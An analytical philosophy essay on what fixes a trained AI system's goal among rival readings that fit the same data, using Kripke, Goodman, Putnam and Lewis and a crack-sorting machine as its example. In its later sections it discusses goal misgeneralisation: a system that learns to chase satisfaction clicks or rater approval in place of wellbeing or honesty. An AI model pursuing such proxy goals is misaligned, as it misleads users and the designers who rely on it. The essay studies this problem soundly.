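# What rules out gerrymandered readings of a learned goal, with or without natural kinds

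## Learned goals and the puzzles of quus and grue

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples. To build one that spots tumours on scans, engineers collect scans, score the system's output on them and adjust the system until the score is high. People then describe the system as having a goal, such as finding tumours. But it was trained on finitely many cases, and infinitely many goals fit all of them but differ on later ones. Most are goals nobody would think of, such as finding tumours until next March and healthy tissue from then on. Hardly anyone believes the system has acquired that goal, but philosophers and engineers disagree about what rules it out.

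The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a version of the problem of gerrymandered readings in the 1940s, as a puzzle about prediction, and Saul Kripke posed another in 1982, as a puzzle about meaning. Many of the replies now offered in the case of machines began as replies to one of these puzzles.

A system's learned goal is whatever its behaviour is directed at, which may differ from the reward or labels that engineers used to train it. The intended goal is what the designers wanted the system to pursue. A reading of a learned goal specifies it fully, including for cases that never came up in training.

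### How a score leaves the goal open

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes training as a selection among functions. Each setting of a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, gives one function from inputs to outputs. A scoring function rates these functions on the training data, and training searches for a setting that scores well. Two settings can both score well and still give different outputs on later data. Which one training finds depends on the model's inductive biases, meaning its leanings towards some functions over others, and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values.

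Take a factory that wants a machine to remove cracked parts from a conveyor belt. Its engineers train the machine on 10,000 parts, all shorter than 57 cm. An inspector labels each part as cracked or sound, and happens to make no mistakes. At the end of training the machine sorts all 10,000 correctly. Here are three readings of its goal:

- C: remove cracked parts.
- C*: remove cracked parts if shorter than 57 cm, otherwise remove sound ones.
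- H: remove what the inspector would call cracked.

The readings give these verdicts:

| Part | C | C* | H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 cm, visible crack | remove | remove | remove |
| 40 cm, sound | keep | keep | keep |
| 60 cm, visible crack | remove | keep | remove |
| 60 cm, sound | keep | remove | keep |
| 40 cm, crack too fine for the inspector to see | remove | remove | keep |

Training included only parts like those in the top two rows. A machine with any of the three goals therefore scores 10,000 out of 10,000, and a procedure that compared only scores could not distinguish between them. Many other goals would earn the same score. If 100 long parts arrive after training, there are 2<sup>100</sup> ways to sort them, about 10<sup>30</sup>, all compatible with a perfect training score.

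C* is a gerrymandered reading that fits all past training but switches to something else at an arbitrary boundary. H is a simple rival reading that also fits all past training and differs from the intended goal, but it has no arbitrary switch, and a machine might plausibly learn it. The misgeneralised goals that Shah and colleagues list, such as following a partner instead of visiting the places that earn reward, look much more like H than C*.

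H even has an advantage over C. The inspector made the labels, so H fits them whether or not the inspector is right, while C fits them only because the inspector got every part right. If the inspector had missed one crack, a machine with goal H would have scored 10,000 and a machine with goal C would have scored 9,999.

### Quus

Kripke's puzzle appears in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. This person now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should have been 5. The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of the two numbers. The objection concerns what this person has meant by "plus" all along, which the sceptic suggests was another function, quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's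 Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every addition the person has done fits quus as well as it fits plus. If the person meant quus, 5 is the answer consistent with past use and 125 is a mistake.

Kripke grants that the sceptic's suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact must make it false, and the sceptic asks which. The person may cite anything in their behaviour, mind or history, and may assume a perfect memory of it. The fact must single out plus over quus, and it must also show why they *ought* to answer 125, not just that they will. Kripke considers and rejects about ten candidates, among them the person's dispositions to answer, the workings of calculating machines, the simplicity of the plus hypothesis and a primitive mental state of meaning plus. His own solution relies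 on a community's practice of agreeing and correcting.

The same problem arises for goals as for words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that an intention or a desire resembles a rule in that some outcomes accord with it and others do not. The entry also reports the philosopher Paul Boghossian's observation that the sceptic's argument uses no facts about the thing that has the meaning. The argument therefore applies to anything with content, whether or not it is a mind. If the sorting machine leaves a 60 cm part on the belt, and everyone agrees that the part has a crack, the sceptic can still ask whether the machine has failed at its goal or succeeded at C*.

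### Grue, and the symmetry between green and grue

Goodman's puzzle concerns evidence. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and people take this to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Now choose some future time t and introduce a new predicate. In the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives, slightly reworded:

x is grue if and only if someone examines x before t and x is green, or nobody examines x before t and x is blue.

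Nothing has to change colour in order to be grue. A grue emerald that a miner examined last year is green and stays green, and a grue emerald that nobody examines until after t is blue and always was. (Some retellings have the stones switch colour on a certain date, which gives a similar puzzle but is a different predicate.)

Every green emerald that a gemmologist records before t is also grue. The records therefore seem to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two hypotheses make conflicting predictions about the first emerald found after t, since a grue one would be blue. Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support predictions about new ones. Green is projectible and grue presumably is not. But Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that this distinction only names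 the solution until someone gives an independent account of projectibility.

Most people's first reaction is that grue is a rigged predicate, because its definition mentions a time. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a restriction of this kind, under which induction may use only predicates whose definitions refer to no particular time or place. Goodman's answer needs one more word:

x is bleen if and only if someone examines x before t and x is blue, or nobody examines x before t and x is green.

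Now consider people whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen". They can define English colours as follows:

x is green if and only if someone examines x before t and x is grue, or nobody examines x before t and x is bleen.
x is blue if and only if someone examines x before t and x is bleen, or nobody examines x before t and x is grue.

Among stones examined before t, the grue ones are exactly the green ones, and among all other stones, the bleen ones are exactly the green ones. The definition of green therefore picks out exactly the green stones. For these speakers, "green" mentions a time and "grue" does not, and their definitions have the same form as the English ones with the words exchanged. Whether a predicate mentions a time depends on the language one starts from, so mentioning a time cannot be what makes a predicate unfit for prediction. Mentioning a time is also not always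 a defect. Being within 30 milliseconds of the big bang is a property tied to a time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* notes that it can occur in good cosmological hypotheses.

The factory's case works the same way. Call a part "cround" if it is shorter than 57 cm and cracked, or at least 57 cm long and sound. In a language with "cround" as a basic word, C* is the short instruction "remove cround parts", and C is now the one that needs an exception for long parts: "remove cround parts if shorter than 57 cm, otherwise remove parts that are not cround".

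Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a neural network in this position. It learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and in all its training images the top-left pixel happens to be red. Then it gets an image in which that pixel is yellow. The training data fit "cat or dog" and "cat or dog, with the answers swapped if the pixel is yellow" equally well. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The intended rule outputs x, and the rival outputs x XOR y, which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. C* has the same structure, with cracks in place of dogs and length in place of the pixel.

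This notation also makes Goodman's symmetry easy to see. Let z be x XOR y. Then x is z XOR y, because applying XOR with the same y twice undoes it, so the same operation turns each rule into the other. Aaronson and colleagues say that the two rules are nearly equally easy to represent in a neural network, but that nobody seriously expects practical systems to fail by learning the rival. Both remarks seem right to most people who work with such networks, so the puzzle is what rules out the rival when it is about as easy to represent.

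### More examples and written instructions

Collecting another 90,000 parts under 57 cm, as an engineer might naturally do, would not help distinguish C from C*, since the two agree about every one of those parts.

Learning theory has an exact version of this point. Classic results guarantee that a rule which fits enough training examples will make few errors on further examples from the same distribution (the same mix of cases). Aaronson and colleagues first extend this guarantee to later use with a different mix. They take every event that has at least some chosen probability ε in later use, and divide its probability in training by its probability in later use. The smallest such ratio (strictly, the greatest lower bound) is ρ. The number of examples the guarantee requires grows slightly faster than 1/ρ. Suppose a tenth of the factory's later parts are 57 cm or longer, and ε is a tenth.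 The event "the part is long" has probability 0.1 in later use and 0 in training, so ρ is 0 and no finite number of examples suffices. The machine may well sort long parts correctly, but its fit to the training data doesn't guarantee that it will.

The engineers could train on longer parts instead. One correctly labelled cracked part of 60 cm would rule out C*, but not the reading that switches at 61 cm. Kripke's sceptic makes the same move by redefining quus so that it differs from plus only for sums larger than any the person is disposed to do. If the factory makes nothing longer than two metres, the engineers can cover every length, but then the switch can depend on the alloy, or on the alloy and the paint colour together. No training set can rule out a switch at the end of training. Every training part goes through the machine before then, so "remove cracked parts until training ends,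 and sound ones afterwards" fits everything the engineers could collect.

Testing the finished machine runs into the same difficulty, because new test cases only make the finite record longer. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models and conclude that success on new test cases, even cases from outside the training distribution, does not establish which rule a model has learned.

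Simple rivals such as H are easier to rule out. The engineers can find parts with cracks that the inspector misses but an X-ray reveals, and label them by the X-ray, so that the labels fit C and not H. This introduces a new rival, "remove what the X-ray would show as cracked", which the engineers then have to consider. An engineer can often guess which simple rivals are plausible and design cases to tell them apart. Guessing is much less useful against gerrymandered readings, because any new case that rules some out leaves endlessly many others.

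The engineers could also tell the machine in words to "remove cracked parts, whatever their length". Wittgenstein considers a similar remedy in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil learns to continue number series on orders such as "+2", with exercises and tests up to 1000. Asked to continue past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil replies that this *is* going on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that "+2" may naturally strike this pupil the way a different order would strike other people, namely to go up in twos as far as 1000, then in fours as far as 2000, with the step growing by 2 again after each further thousand. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because the pupil's version agrees with all of them. Adding "do the same thing each time" doesn't help either, because the pupil thinks they are already doing so.

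In Kripke's version of the remedy, someone explains that adding x and y meant counting out x marbles, counting out y more, pushing the heaps together and counting the lot. The sceptic then asks what "count" meant. Perhaps it meant "quount", which agrees with counting except for heaps formed by combining large ones, where it gives 5. Any further rule that explains "count" will contain words the sceptic can question in turn, which leads to a regress of interpretations. Wittgenstein wrote that "any interpretation still hangs in the air along with what it interprets", and he took the regress to show that grasping a rule cannot, at bottom, be a matter of interpreting it. In the factory example, "cracked" and "whatever their length" are therefore further terms for which the machine has some reading or other.

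In practice, an instruction can help a great deal. A language model has learned from text in which people call bridges and femurs cracked, as well as teacups, so it has evidence about how the word applies to long objects, which the 10,000 parts did not provide. But that text is also a finite record of how people use the word, so deviant ways of extending the word to new cases fit it too.

The regress also differs from the everyday incompleteness of instructions. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, notes that users often don't specify everything they want, especially which things in the environment should stay as they are. A system can reduce that problem by asking the user a question, but this doesn't answer the sceptic, who can reinterpret the words of the user's reply as well.

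### Four questions

Debates about quus and grue often run several issues together, and with machines the risk is greater, because there are designers in the picture as well as a learner. At least four questions need separate answers:

- What makes C, and not C* or H, the goal that the machine has?
- What causes training to produce a machine with goal C?
- What justifies anyone in expecting the machine to act on C when the first long part arrives?
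- What makes C the thing that the designers meant?

The question of what makes C the machine's goal is Kripke's question applied to a machine. It concerns what the fact consists in, not how anyone could find it out, which is why Kripke's sceptic can grant perfect knowledge of everything else. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the general task as working out a system's beliefs and desires from the algorithm it runs, the states it is in and the relevant facts about its environment. This task descends from radical interpretation, a programme that Donald Davidson and David Lewis set out for human beings in the 1970s.

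Shah and colleagues use a weaker criterion. They count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal in a given setting if the system performs the corresponding task well there, whether or not it represents the goal internally. This is enough to describe a failure once the behaviour has diverged. On the 10,000 training parts, though, the machine's behaviour is consistent with C, C* and H at once, so the criterion does not determine which of them the machine has.

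*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that language models have no goals, intentions or values, and that alignment work consists in constraining the conditions under which people produce and receive the models' outputs. If that is right, asking what constitutes a language model's goal rests on a false assumption. The paper's reason is that the outputs come from statistical processes. This seems insufficient, because a description of how a system generates its outputs leaves open whether those outputs are directed at anything. Denying goals also leaves the practical problem unsolved. The sorting machine will do something with a cracked 60 cm part, and one can still ask what training caused it to do and what anyone should expect.

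Shah and colleagues give a general explanation that when several functions score equally well, inductive biases and chance determine which one training reaches. Wittgenstein warns against treating this kind of causal explanation as an account of what following a rule is. People go by a signpost because they have been trained to, but that explains how they came to do it, "not what this going-by-the-sign really consists in".

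Kripke's argument alone does not support the conclusion Barman and colleagues draw from it, that one should not expect models to learn rules from finite use. The argument applies equally to children who learn arithmetic from a few hundred sums, and most of them go on to add large numbers correctly. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do the same, and Barman and colleagues also report some.

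The question of what justifies expecting C is Goodman's. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, distinguishes it from the older problem of David Hume, who argued that past regularities do not by themselves justify any prediction. Goodman accepts Hume's point and asks why people treat some generalisations as legitimate conjectures and dismiss others that fit the data equally well. Replying that every prediction might fail does not answer this question, because it applies equally to C and C* and so gives no reason to expect C. Scorzato offers a solution, but reports that none is widely accepted seventy years after Goodman's book.

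Kripke's puzzle applies to the designers in its original form. Perhaps none of them ever thought about a 60 cm part. Wittgenstein discusses a teacher who gave the order "+2" and claims to have known at the time that 1002 should follow 1000. He accepts this if it means only that the teacher would have answered "1002" if asked. The designers, if asked, would presumably have said that long cracked parts should go too. One of the main disputes about dispositions is whether what people would have said can determine what they meant.

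Answering one of the four questions may leave the others open. Suppose the machine's camera scales every part to the same size, so the network receives no information about length. Training then cannot produce C*. This partly explains why the machine treats long parts like short ones, and it gives the engineers good reason to expect that it will. But they cannot infer from it whether the machine's goal is C or H, or what they themselves meant by "cracked".

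### Metaphysical realism and the redescription test

One family of replies to Goodman appeals to metaphysical realism, which here means the view that some divisions among properties, such as green over grue, are privileged independently of any mind, language or learner. Philosophers call the degree to which a property marks a real similarity among things, rather than an arbitrary grouping, its naturalness. A metaphysical realist holds that green things are alike in a way that grue things are not, and that this would be so even if nobody had ever sorted anything. "Metaphysical realism" is often used more broadly for the belief in a world independent of human thought, but that belief is not enough to answer Goodman. Someone can be sure that emeralds exist whether or not anyone thinks about them, and still doubt that any one way of classifying them is privileged. Goodman went further and denied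 that there is a single world behind the different descriptions people give.

Natural properties differ from natural kinds. A natural property is a respect in which things can be alike, such as having negative charge. A natural kind is a class of things, such as gold or tigers, whose members share many properties, so that what we learn about a few of them tends to hold for the rest. Being cracked may well be a fairly natural property, but cracked things do not form a kind, because a cracked teacup, a cracked femur and a cracked steel bracket have little else in common. A reply that could appeal only to natural kinds would therefore not help the factory. To defend C, a realist needs the more modest claim that being cracked is more natural than being cround.

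Goodman's symmetry argument also provides a test for replies, the redescription test. We replace the ordinary predicates in a reply with grue-like ones and check whether it still favours the ordinary reading. One reply is that C is the better reading because C* makes a special exception for long parts. This reply fails the test, because once "cround" is a basic word, C is the reading with the exception and the same reply favours C*. Another reply is that training cannot have produced C* because the camera scales every part to the same size. Speakers who use "cround" can state this too, perhaps at greater length. The reply passes the test because the network still receives the same kind of picture from a long cracked part as from a short one, and the machine still removes both.

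A reply can fail the test and still be right. A metaphysical realist can object that the swap is illegitimate because it replaces a privileged predicate with an arbitrary one. But this objection assumes metaphysical realism, so anyone who makes it has to defend that view too. Anyone who doesn't want to defend it can look for another reason to start from "cracked" rather than "cround", perhaps in how human minds work or in how the machine learns.

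## Objective naturalness as a constraint on what can be meant

David Lewis defended metaphysical realism and used it to answer both puzzles. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), he argued that what people's words and thoughts are about depends partly on how natural the candidates are. He was responding to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, whose argument leaves open even more than Kripke's does.

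### Putnam's reshuffling of referents

Suppose there are three parts on the belt, and a small language has a name for each of them and two predicates, "cracked" and "long". Only part 1 is cracked and only part 3 is long. Now reshuffle the referents by putting part 2 in place of part 1, part 3 in place of part 2, and part 1 in place of part 3:

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Reshuffled interpretation |
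| --- | --- | --- |
| "One" | part 1 | part 2 |
| "Two" | part 2 | part 3 |
| "Three" | part 3 | part 1 |
| "cracked" | applies to part 1 | applies to part 2 |
| "long" | applies to part 3 | applies to part 1 |

"One is cracked" and "Nothing is both cracked and long" are true on both interpretations, and "Two is cracked" is false on both. Even complicated sentences keep their truth values, because the change to the names and the change to the predicates cancel out. This works for any number of objects.

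The argument also covers the truth values that sentences would have in other possible situations. In Putnam's example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in any situation where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree. He chooses their referents in the remaining situations so that "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same situations as before. So if an interpretation only has to get the truth values of sentences right, "cat" has no determinate referent.

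Sud, in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, distinguishes Putnam's problem from Kripke's. Kripke's sceptic questions what whole sentences mean, such as sentences about sums too large for anyone to write down, while Putnam can grant the meaning of every sentence and still question what the words refer to. Putnam's problem looks fairly harmless for a sorting machine, because if "the machine has removed the cracked parts" is true in the same situations on both interpretations, the machine also succeeds and fails in the same situations.

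But Lewis shows that a similar swap works on beliefs and desires, where it is a more serious problem. Suppose we interpret an agent by assigning a probability and a desirability to each possible world. The interpretation fits if the agent would do what has the highest expected desirability, whatever evidence it got. Suppose also that the sorting machine receives the same images and makes the same movements in two worlds. In world A the factory melts down the removed parts, and in world B somebody fits them into aircraft. One interpretation gives A probability 0.3 and desirability 10, and gives B probability 0.1 and desirability −10. Together the two worlds contribute 3 − 1 = 2 to the machine's expected desirability. If we exchange the two pairs of numbers, the worlds still contribute −1 + 3 = 2.

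Both interpretations therefore fit everything the machine would do under every possible input, even though on the second one it wants cracked parts to end up in aircraft. A training set covers far fewer inputs, so it can't rule out either interpretation.

### Balancing fit against eligibility

Lewis took it as obvious that words and thoughts have fairly determinate contents, and concluded that something besides fit must constrain them. He proposed, crediting G. H. Merrill, that this constraint is the eligibility of what an interpretation assigns. More natural properties are more eligible, and the correct interpretation best balances fit with eligibility. An interpretation can still assign grue to a word, since people do manage to refer to it. But if assigning green and assigning grue fit equally well, the interpretation that assigns green is correct.

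The same goes for desires. In Lewis's example, a person seems to want a long life. Their behaviour might fit equally well with wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case wanting a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Lewis rules out the second desire because it is so unnatural, and holds that the person wants a long life.

The view also gives attractive results for some scientific terms. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, discusses the word "mass" as physicists used it before the twentieth century. Hartry Field had argued that their usage fits rest mass and relativistic mass equally well, and so the word was indeterminate between them. People now tend to say that Newton was talking about mass all along, and by "mass" they mean rest mass. If they are right, something besides usage must have made Newton's word refer to rest mass, and the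 greater naturalness of rest mass could do this.

Putnam objects to any constraint of this kind. If a realist says that "cracked" refers to the most eligible candidate, that claim is one more sentence, and a reshuffle can reinterpret "eligible" along with the rest. Putnam calls such additions just more theory. Lewis replies that the correct interpretation has to *conform* to the constraint, not just make a sentence about it true. The engineers' instruction to remove cracked parts "whatever their length" failed against the sceptic because its words needed interpreting too. Eligibility isn't an instruction, so it doesn't start the same regress. This seems to be a good reply, but it means accepting that what people mean depends partly on facts that they neither chose nor need to know about.

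### Counting connectives

Comparing eligibility requires degrees of naturalness. Lewis starts from the perfectly natural properties, which he expects physics to discover. Mass and charge are likely examples. Every other property is more natural the shorter its shortest definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. As a toy version, Williams suggests measuring length by counting logical connectives.

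Take a language with the predicates G for "green", B for "blue" and E for "someone examines it before t", and with the connectives "and", "or" and "not":

- green: G (no connectives)
- grue: (E and G) or (not E and B) (four connectives)

No shorter formula for grue is possible in this language. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, the two counts are swapped, so a plain count of connectives fails the redescription test. Lewis's version differs because it counts connectives in only one vocabulary, the one for perfectly natural properties, which includes neither "green" nor "grue". Suppose that, starting from physics, "green" takes 1,000 connectives to define, "blue" takes 1,000 and "examined before t" takes 5,000. The formula for grue uses "examined before t" twice and has four connectives of its own, so the full definition takes 1,000 + 1,000 + 2 × 5,000 + 4 = 12,004. There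 may be a shorter way to define grue, but it is hard to see how it could take fewer than 1,000 connectives. Someone could also invent a grue-like version of "charge" and start from that, and Lewis's answer to this depends entirely on metaphysical realism.

He treats quus in the same way. If "+" is available, "z is the sum of x and y" needs no connectives: z = x + y. For quus we have to write something like:

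(x < 57 and y < 57 and z = x + y) or (not (x < 57 and y < 57) and z = 5)

This has six connectives, and the "or" in the middle is the one Lewis means when he writes that "quadding is worse by a disjunction" (he calls Kripke's function "quaddition"). He thinks the naive answer to Kripke is right, namely that to add is to go on in the same way when the numbers get large, while to quadd is to do something different. But people are entitled to that answer only if some ways of going on really are more alike than others.

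On Lewis's account, a person can intend to add without any special fact that singles out plus, because "addition can win by default". Someone could intend to quadd, for instance if they decided tomorrow to tease philosophers by quadding. The addition interpretation would then fit them badly. Without a decision like that, the person has the more eligible intention, which is to add.

In the factory, C beats C* for the same reason. With K for "cracked" and L for "at least 57 cm long", C* targets the parts that are (K or L) and not (K and L). Specifying this target requires four connectives and uses the definitions of K and L twice each.

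This is an account of what makes C the machine's goal, and it gives the engineers no assurance about what the machine will do. For Lewis, eligibility is part of what it is to have a content, and he says explicitly that it is not a psychological finding that minds happen to be drawn to natural properties. If training has produced a machine that would leave a cracked 60 cm part on the belt, C fits that machine less well, and C* may be the correct reading.

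### Logical words and numbers

Counting connectives assumes that "and", "or" and "not" are the right connectives to count. Grue needs only one connective if we allow "if ..., then ..., otherwise ...", and C* needs only one if we allow XOR. A list of perfectly natural properties does not determine which connectives are basic, and Williams has to add them to Lewis's theory by stipulation.

The philosopher Theodore Sider removes this gap by extending naturalness beyond properties. In *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), he calls the extended notion "structure" and applies it to expressions of every kind, including logical ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, he holds that at least one of "and" and "or" matches the world's structure, as does at least one of "some" and "all".

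Sider also gives a Kripke-style argument for the extension. He asks what ensures that "everything" means everything, rather than something that works the same way in every sentence he has uttered so far but behaves bizarrely in new ones. The engineers face the same problem when they tell the machine to remove *every* cracked part. Even if "cracked" means cracked, "every" might not cover parts over 57 cm. Natural properties alone don't rule this out, because the problem is now in the quantifier rather than in a property.

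Sud notes two ways to resist Sider. One is to appeal to what speakers would say if they were perfectly rational and could produce any sentence. The other is to appeal to the most natural pattern that roughly matches what they actually say. Either might determine the meaning of every sentence without help from logical structure. Sud therefore takes the meaning of every sentence as given, as Putnam does, and offers two results on that assumption.

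His first result assumes that there is a proposition the language cannot express. He then interprets "something" in the normal way except for one property. Attributing this property to anything would state the inexpressible proposition. When applied to the property, "something" yields an arbitrary claim, such as that monkeys fly. No predicate of the language stands for the property, so every sentence keeps its meaning. Every predicate also keeps its natural referent, but "something" has a bizarre one.

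The second result makes a somewhat stronger assumption and extends to predicates. Sud takes a predicate that can't apply to anything, such as "not identical to itself", and reassigns it to a perfectly natural property that no actual thing could have. He then changes the meanings of the logical words to compensate, so that every sentence means what it did before. He concludes that anyone who accepts natural properties because of Putnam's argument should also accept natural logical meanings. That seems right, but Sider's argument matters more for goals. Sud's interpretations agree about which situations make each sentence true, so a machine told to remove every cracked part would succeed in the same situations under any of them.

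Paul Boghossian has raised a different difficulty, doubting that a single notion of naturalness covers both properties like green and mathematical functions like addition. Charge counts as a natural property because charged things resemble one another and because charge figures in laws. Plus and quus have no effects on anything. The count above also took "+" as given, without justifying it.

Lewis has a possible reply, because he compares the activities of adding and quadding, and activities are things people do. But it is unclear what makes all cases of adding alike, if not that they follow one function. A more promising reply draws on a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Eddon, that certain relations among masses are themselves perfectly natural. One such relation holds between 5 kg, 7 kg and 12 kg, because 12 is the sum of 5 and 7. If this is right, addition has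 a counterpart in physics. An object of 68 kg and one of 57 kg together have a mass of 125 kg, not 5 kg. This would help rule out quus, though many functions that people compute have no such counterpart.

### The distance from physics to shoes

Lewis foresaw the worry that his view makes quarks better candidates for reference than anything people care about. People talked about shoes long before they had heard of quarks, and physics has no words for shoes. Lewis answered that the correct interpretation is the best one on balance, and that quarks fit ordinary talk badly. He wrote that long chains of definition connect cats, pencils and puddles to the perfectly natural properties, but that utterly ineligible things would need far longer chains.

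Nobody has produced one of these chains. Williams says he does not know what a microphysical definition of shoes, string or sealing wax would look like. In 1995 Sider raised the further worry that green things reflect light in so many ways that perhaps only an infinite definition could cover them all. If "green" and "grue" both have only infinite definitions, then they are equally natural on Lewis's measure and the reply to Goodman fails.

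Definitional length also seems to give wrong verdicts. Any consistent body of sentences comes out true on some interpretation that is entirely about numbers. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, uses this fact against Lewis, and Drobňák (2022), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, explains why it is harder to answer than Putnam's reshuffling. A reshuffled interpretation adds a complication to the ordinary one, so its definitions should always be longer. The numerical interpretation is defined in arithmetic, so more complicated microphysics would lengthen the ordinary definitions without lengthening the numerical ones. The numerical interpretation could therefore score better in a world much like ours but with more complicated microphysics, and people there would be talking about numbers when they seemed to be talking about ordinary objects.

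Defenders of objective naturalness could revise the metaphysics to say that geology and biology discover perfectly natural properties too, as Jonathan Schaffer has argued. That would help fix the meaning of "cracked", since engineers have a science of fracture. Williams points out that it would help less with terms for artefacts or with ethical terms, which no science covers.

Another option is to take "more natural than" as basic and give up on definitions. But an interpretation assigns many properties at once, and Williams shows that their rankings can conflict. Say that three interpretations differ over "rock", "tree" and "human":

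| Word | Most natural | Middle | Least natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "rock" | first interpretation | second | third |
| "tree" | second interpretation | third | first |
| "human" | third interpretation | first | second |

The first interpretation is more natural than the second on two of the three words, the second is more natural than the third on two, and the third is more natural than the first on two. Choosing among them requires amounts of naturalness that can be added up, which definitional length supplied. Williams also considers measuring length from an ordinary language such as English, which would make eligibility relative to a community.

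### What Lewis himself believed

Another defence holds that these objections target a theory Lewis never held. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, argues that Lewis worked out the simple magnet view, on which each word is drawn to the most natural referent that fits its use, for the sake of the argument with Putnam. In Lewis's own theory, conventions link whole sentences to the conditions in which people may utter them. These conventions rest on beliefs, desires and expectations, which Lewis ties to their typical causes and effects. A state that round things typically cause, for example, is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. These causal ties rule out arithmetical interpretations before anyone needs to compare naturalness.

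Scholars disagree about whether Lewis endorsed the magnet theory. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, treats the reply to Putnam as Lewis's most direct statement of his view. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride say they have decisive evidence that Lewis endorsed the theory, but Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, is unconvinced. Weatherson (2013), in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, partly sides with Schwarz, holding that Lewis's theory, correctly understood, escapes the objections in Williams's 2007 paper. Lewis wrote in *Putnam's Paradox* that it would be better to start with attitudes and go on to language, which supports Schwarz.

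For a sorting machine, it doesn't much matter who is right, because the machine has no language or conventions. The relevant part of Lewis's theory is the part about desires, where he did appeal to naturalness. Schwarz thinks he hardly needed to. Suppose Mary orders mushroom soup. Her behaviour also fits a desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Lewis would rule this desire out as unnatural, but Schwarz suggests we can rule it out simply because people in general don't want such things. Mary's order equally fits a desire for a saucer of mud, combined with a belief that ordering mushroom soup will get her one. Mud is about as natural as soup, so naturalness doesn't help here, and Lewis himself has to rely on the principle that people don't have a basic desire for mud.

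That principle comes from long acquaintance with people, and we have no comparable knowledge of what sorting machines want. Lewis's general rule is to attribute attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the agent's life. It is unclear which attitudes those would be for a machine whose whole life consisted of being scored against an inspector's labels, and wanting to match the inspector might be a very reasonable one.

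There is also a technical problem about where in a desire to look for the natural properties. Lewis represents an agent's values by assigning a number to each complete way things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is not obvious how to extract the properties the agent supposedly desires from such an assignment. An agent with an ordinary goal will also assign probabilities and values to countless gerrymandered conditions, and those can't all count against the interpretation.

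### Cracks, honesty and wellbeing

Suppose "cracked" has a finite definition in terms of physics, perhaps a million connectives long. A gerrymandered version can be only slightly longer. "Cracked, and on the belt before t" might add only ten connectives, a hundred-thousandth of the total. That difference may seem too small to decide between the two readings.

Ranking readings by length can rule out gerrymandered ones, as long as the readings fit training equally well. If a gerrymandered reading is an ordinary one plus an arbitrary clause, removing the clause always leaves a shorter reading that fits just as well. The reading with the clause therefore never ranks first, however remote "cracked" is from physics. The same holds for "honest" and "wellbeing", if they have finite definitions at all.

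The choice between readings is less clear when they don't fit the labels equally well. Suppose the inspector missed one crack. "Remove cracked parts, apart from that one" now fits the labels better than plain C does, but it is unclear whether the better fit outweighs the extra clause. Lewis says that the trade-off between fit and eligibility is vague, and he accepts some indeterminacy as a result. Identifying the goal of a real system trained on labels with thousands of mistakes would require a much more definite trade-off.

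Simple rival readings are a bigger problem. H, the goal of removing what the inspector would call cracked, has no clause to delete. But defining H requires describing a person's eyesight, judgement and speech, whereas defining a crack only requires describing a gap in a solid object. C, the intended goal, therefore probably has the shorter definition, so Lewis's measure seems to favour it here.

With other goals the comparison is less favourable. Suppose the designers want a system to be honest, and they train it on the verdicts of human raters. The rival goal is to say what raters would mark as honest. Honesty depends on beliefs and intentions, so both goals have to be defined in psychological terms, and it is unclear which definition is longer. Now suppose the designers want the system to promote users' wellbeing, and they train it using a button that users click when they feel satisfied.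 A click is a simple physical event. A physical definition of wellbeing, if there is one, is surely far longer than that of a click. The goal of getting clicks fits the training and is more eligible, so on Lewis's account it would be the system's goal by default.

Lewis did not claim that eligibility settles every such case. W. V. Quine asked what shows that a foreign word refers to rabbits rather than to undetached parts of rabbits or brief stages of them. In a footnote, Lewis concedes that these alternatives seem only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all. They are more like H than C*, because each is a reasonable thing to mean and involves no arbitrary switch.

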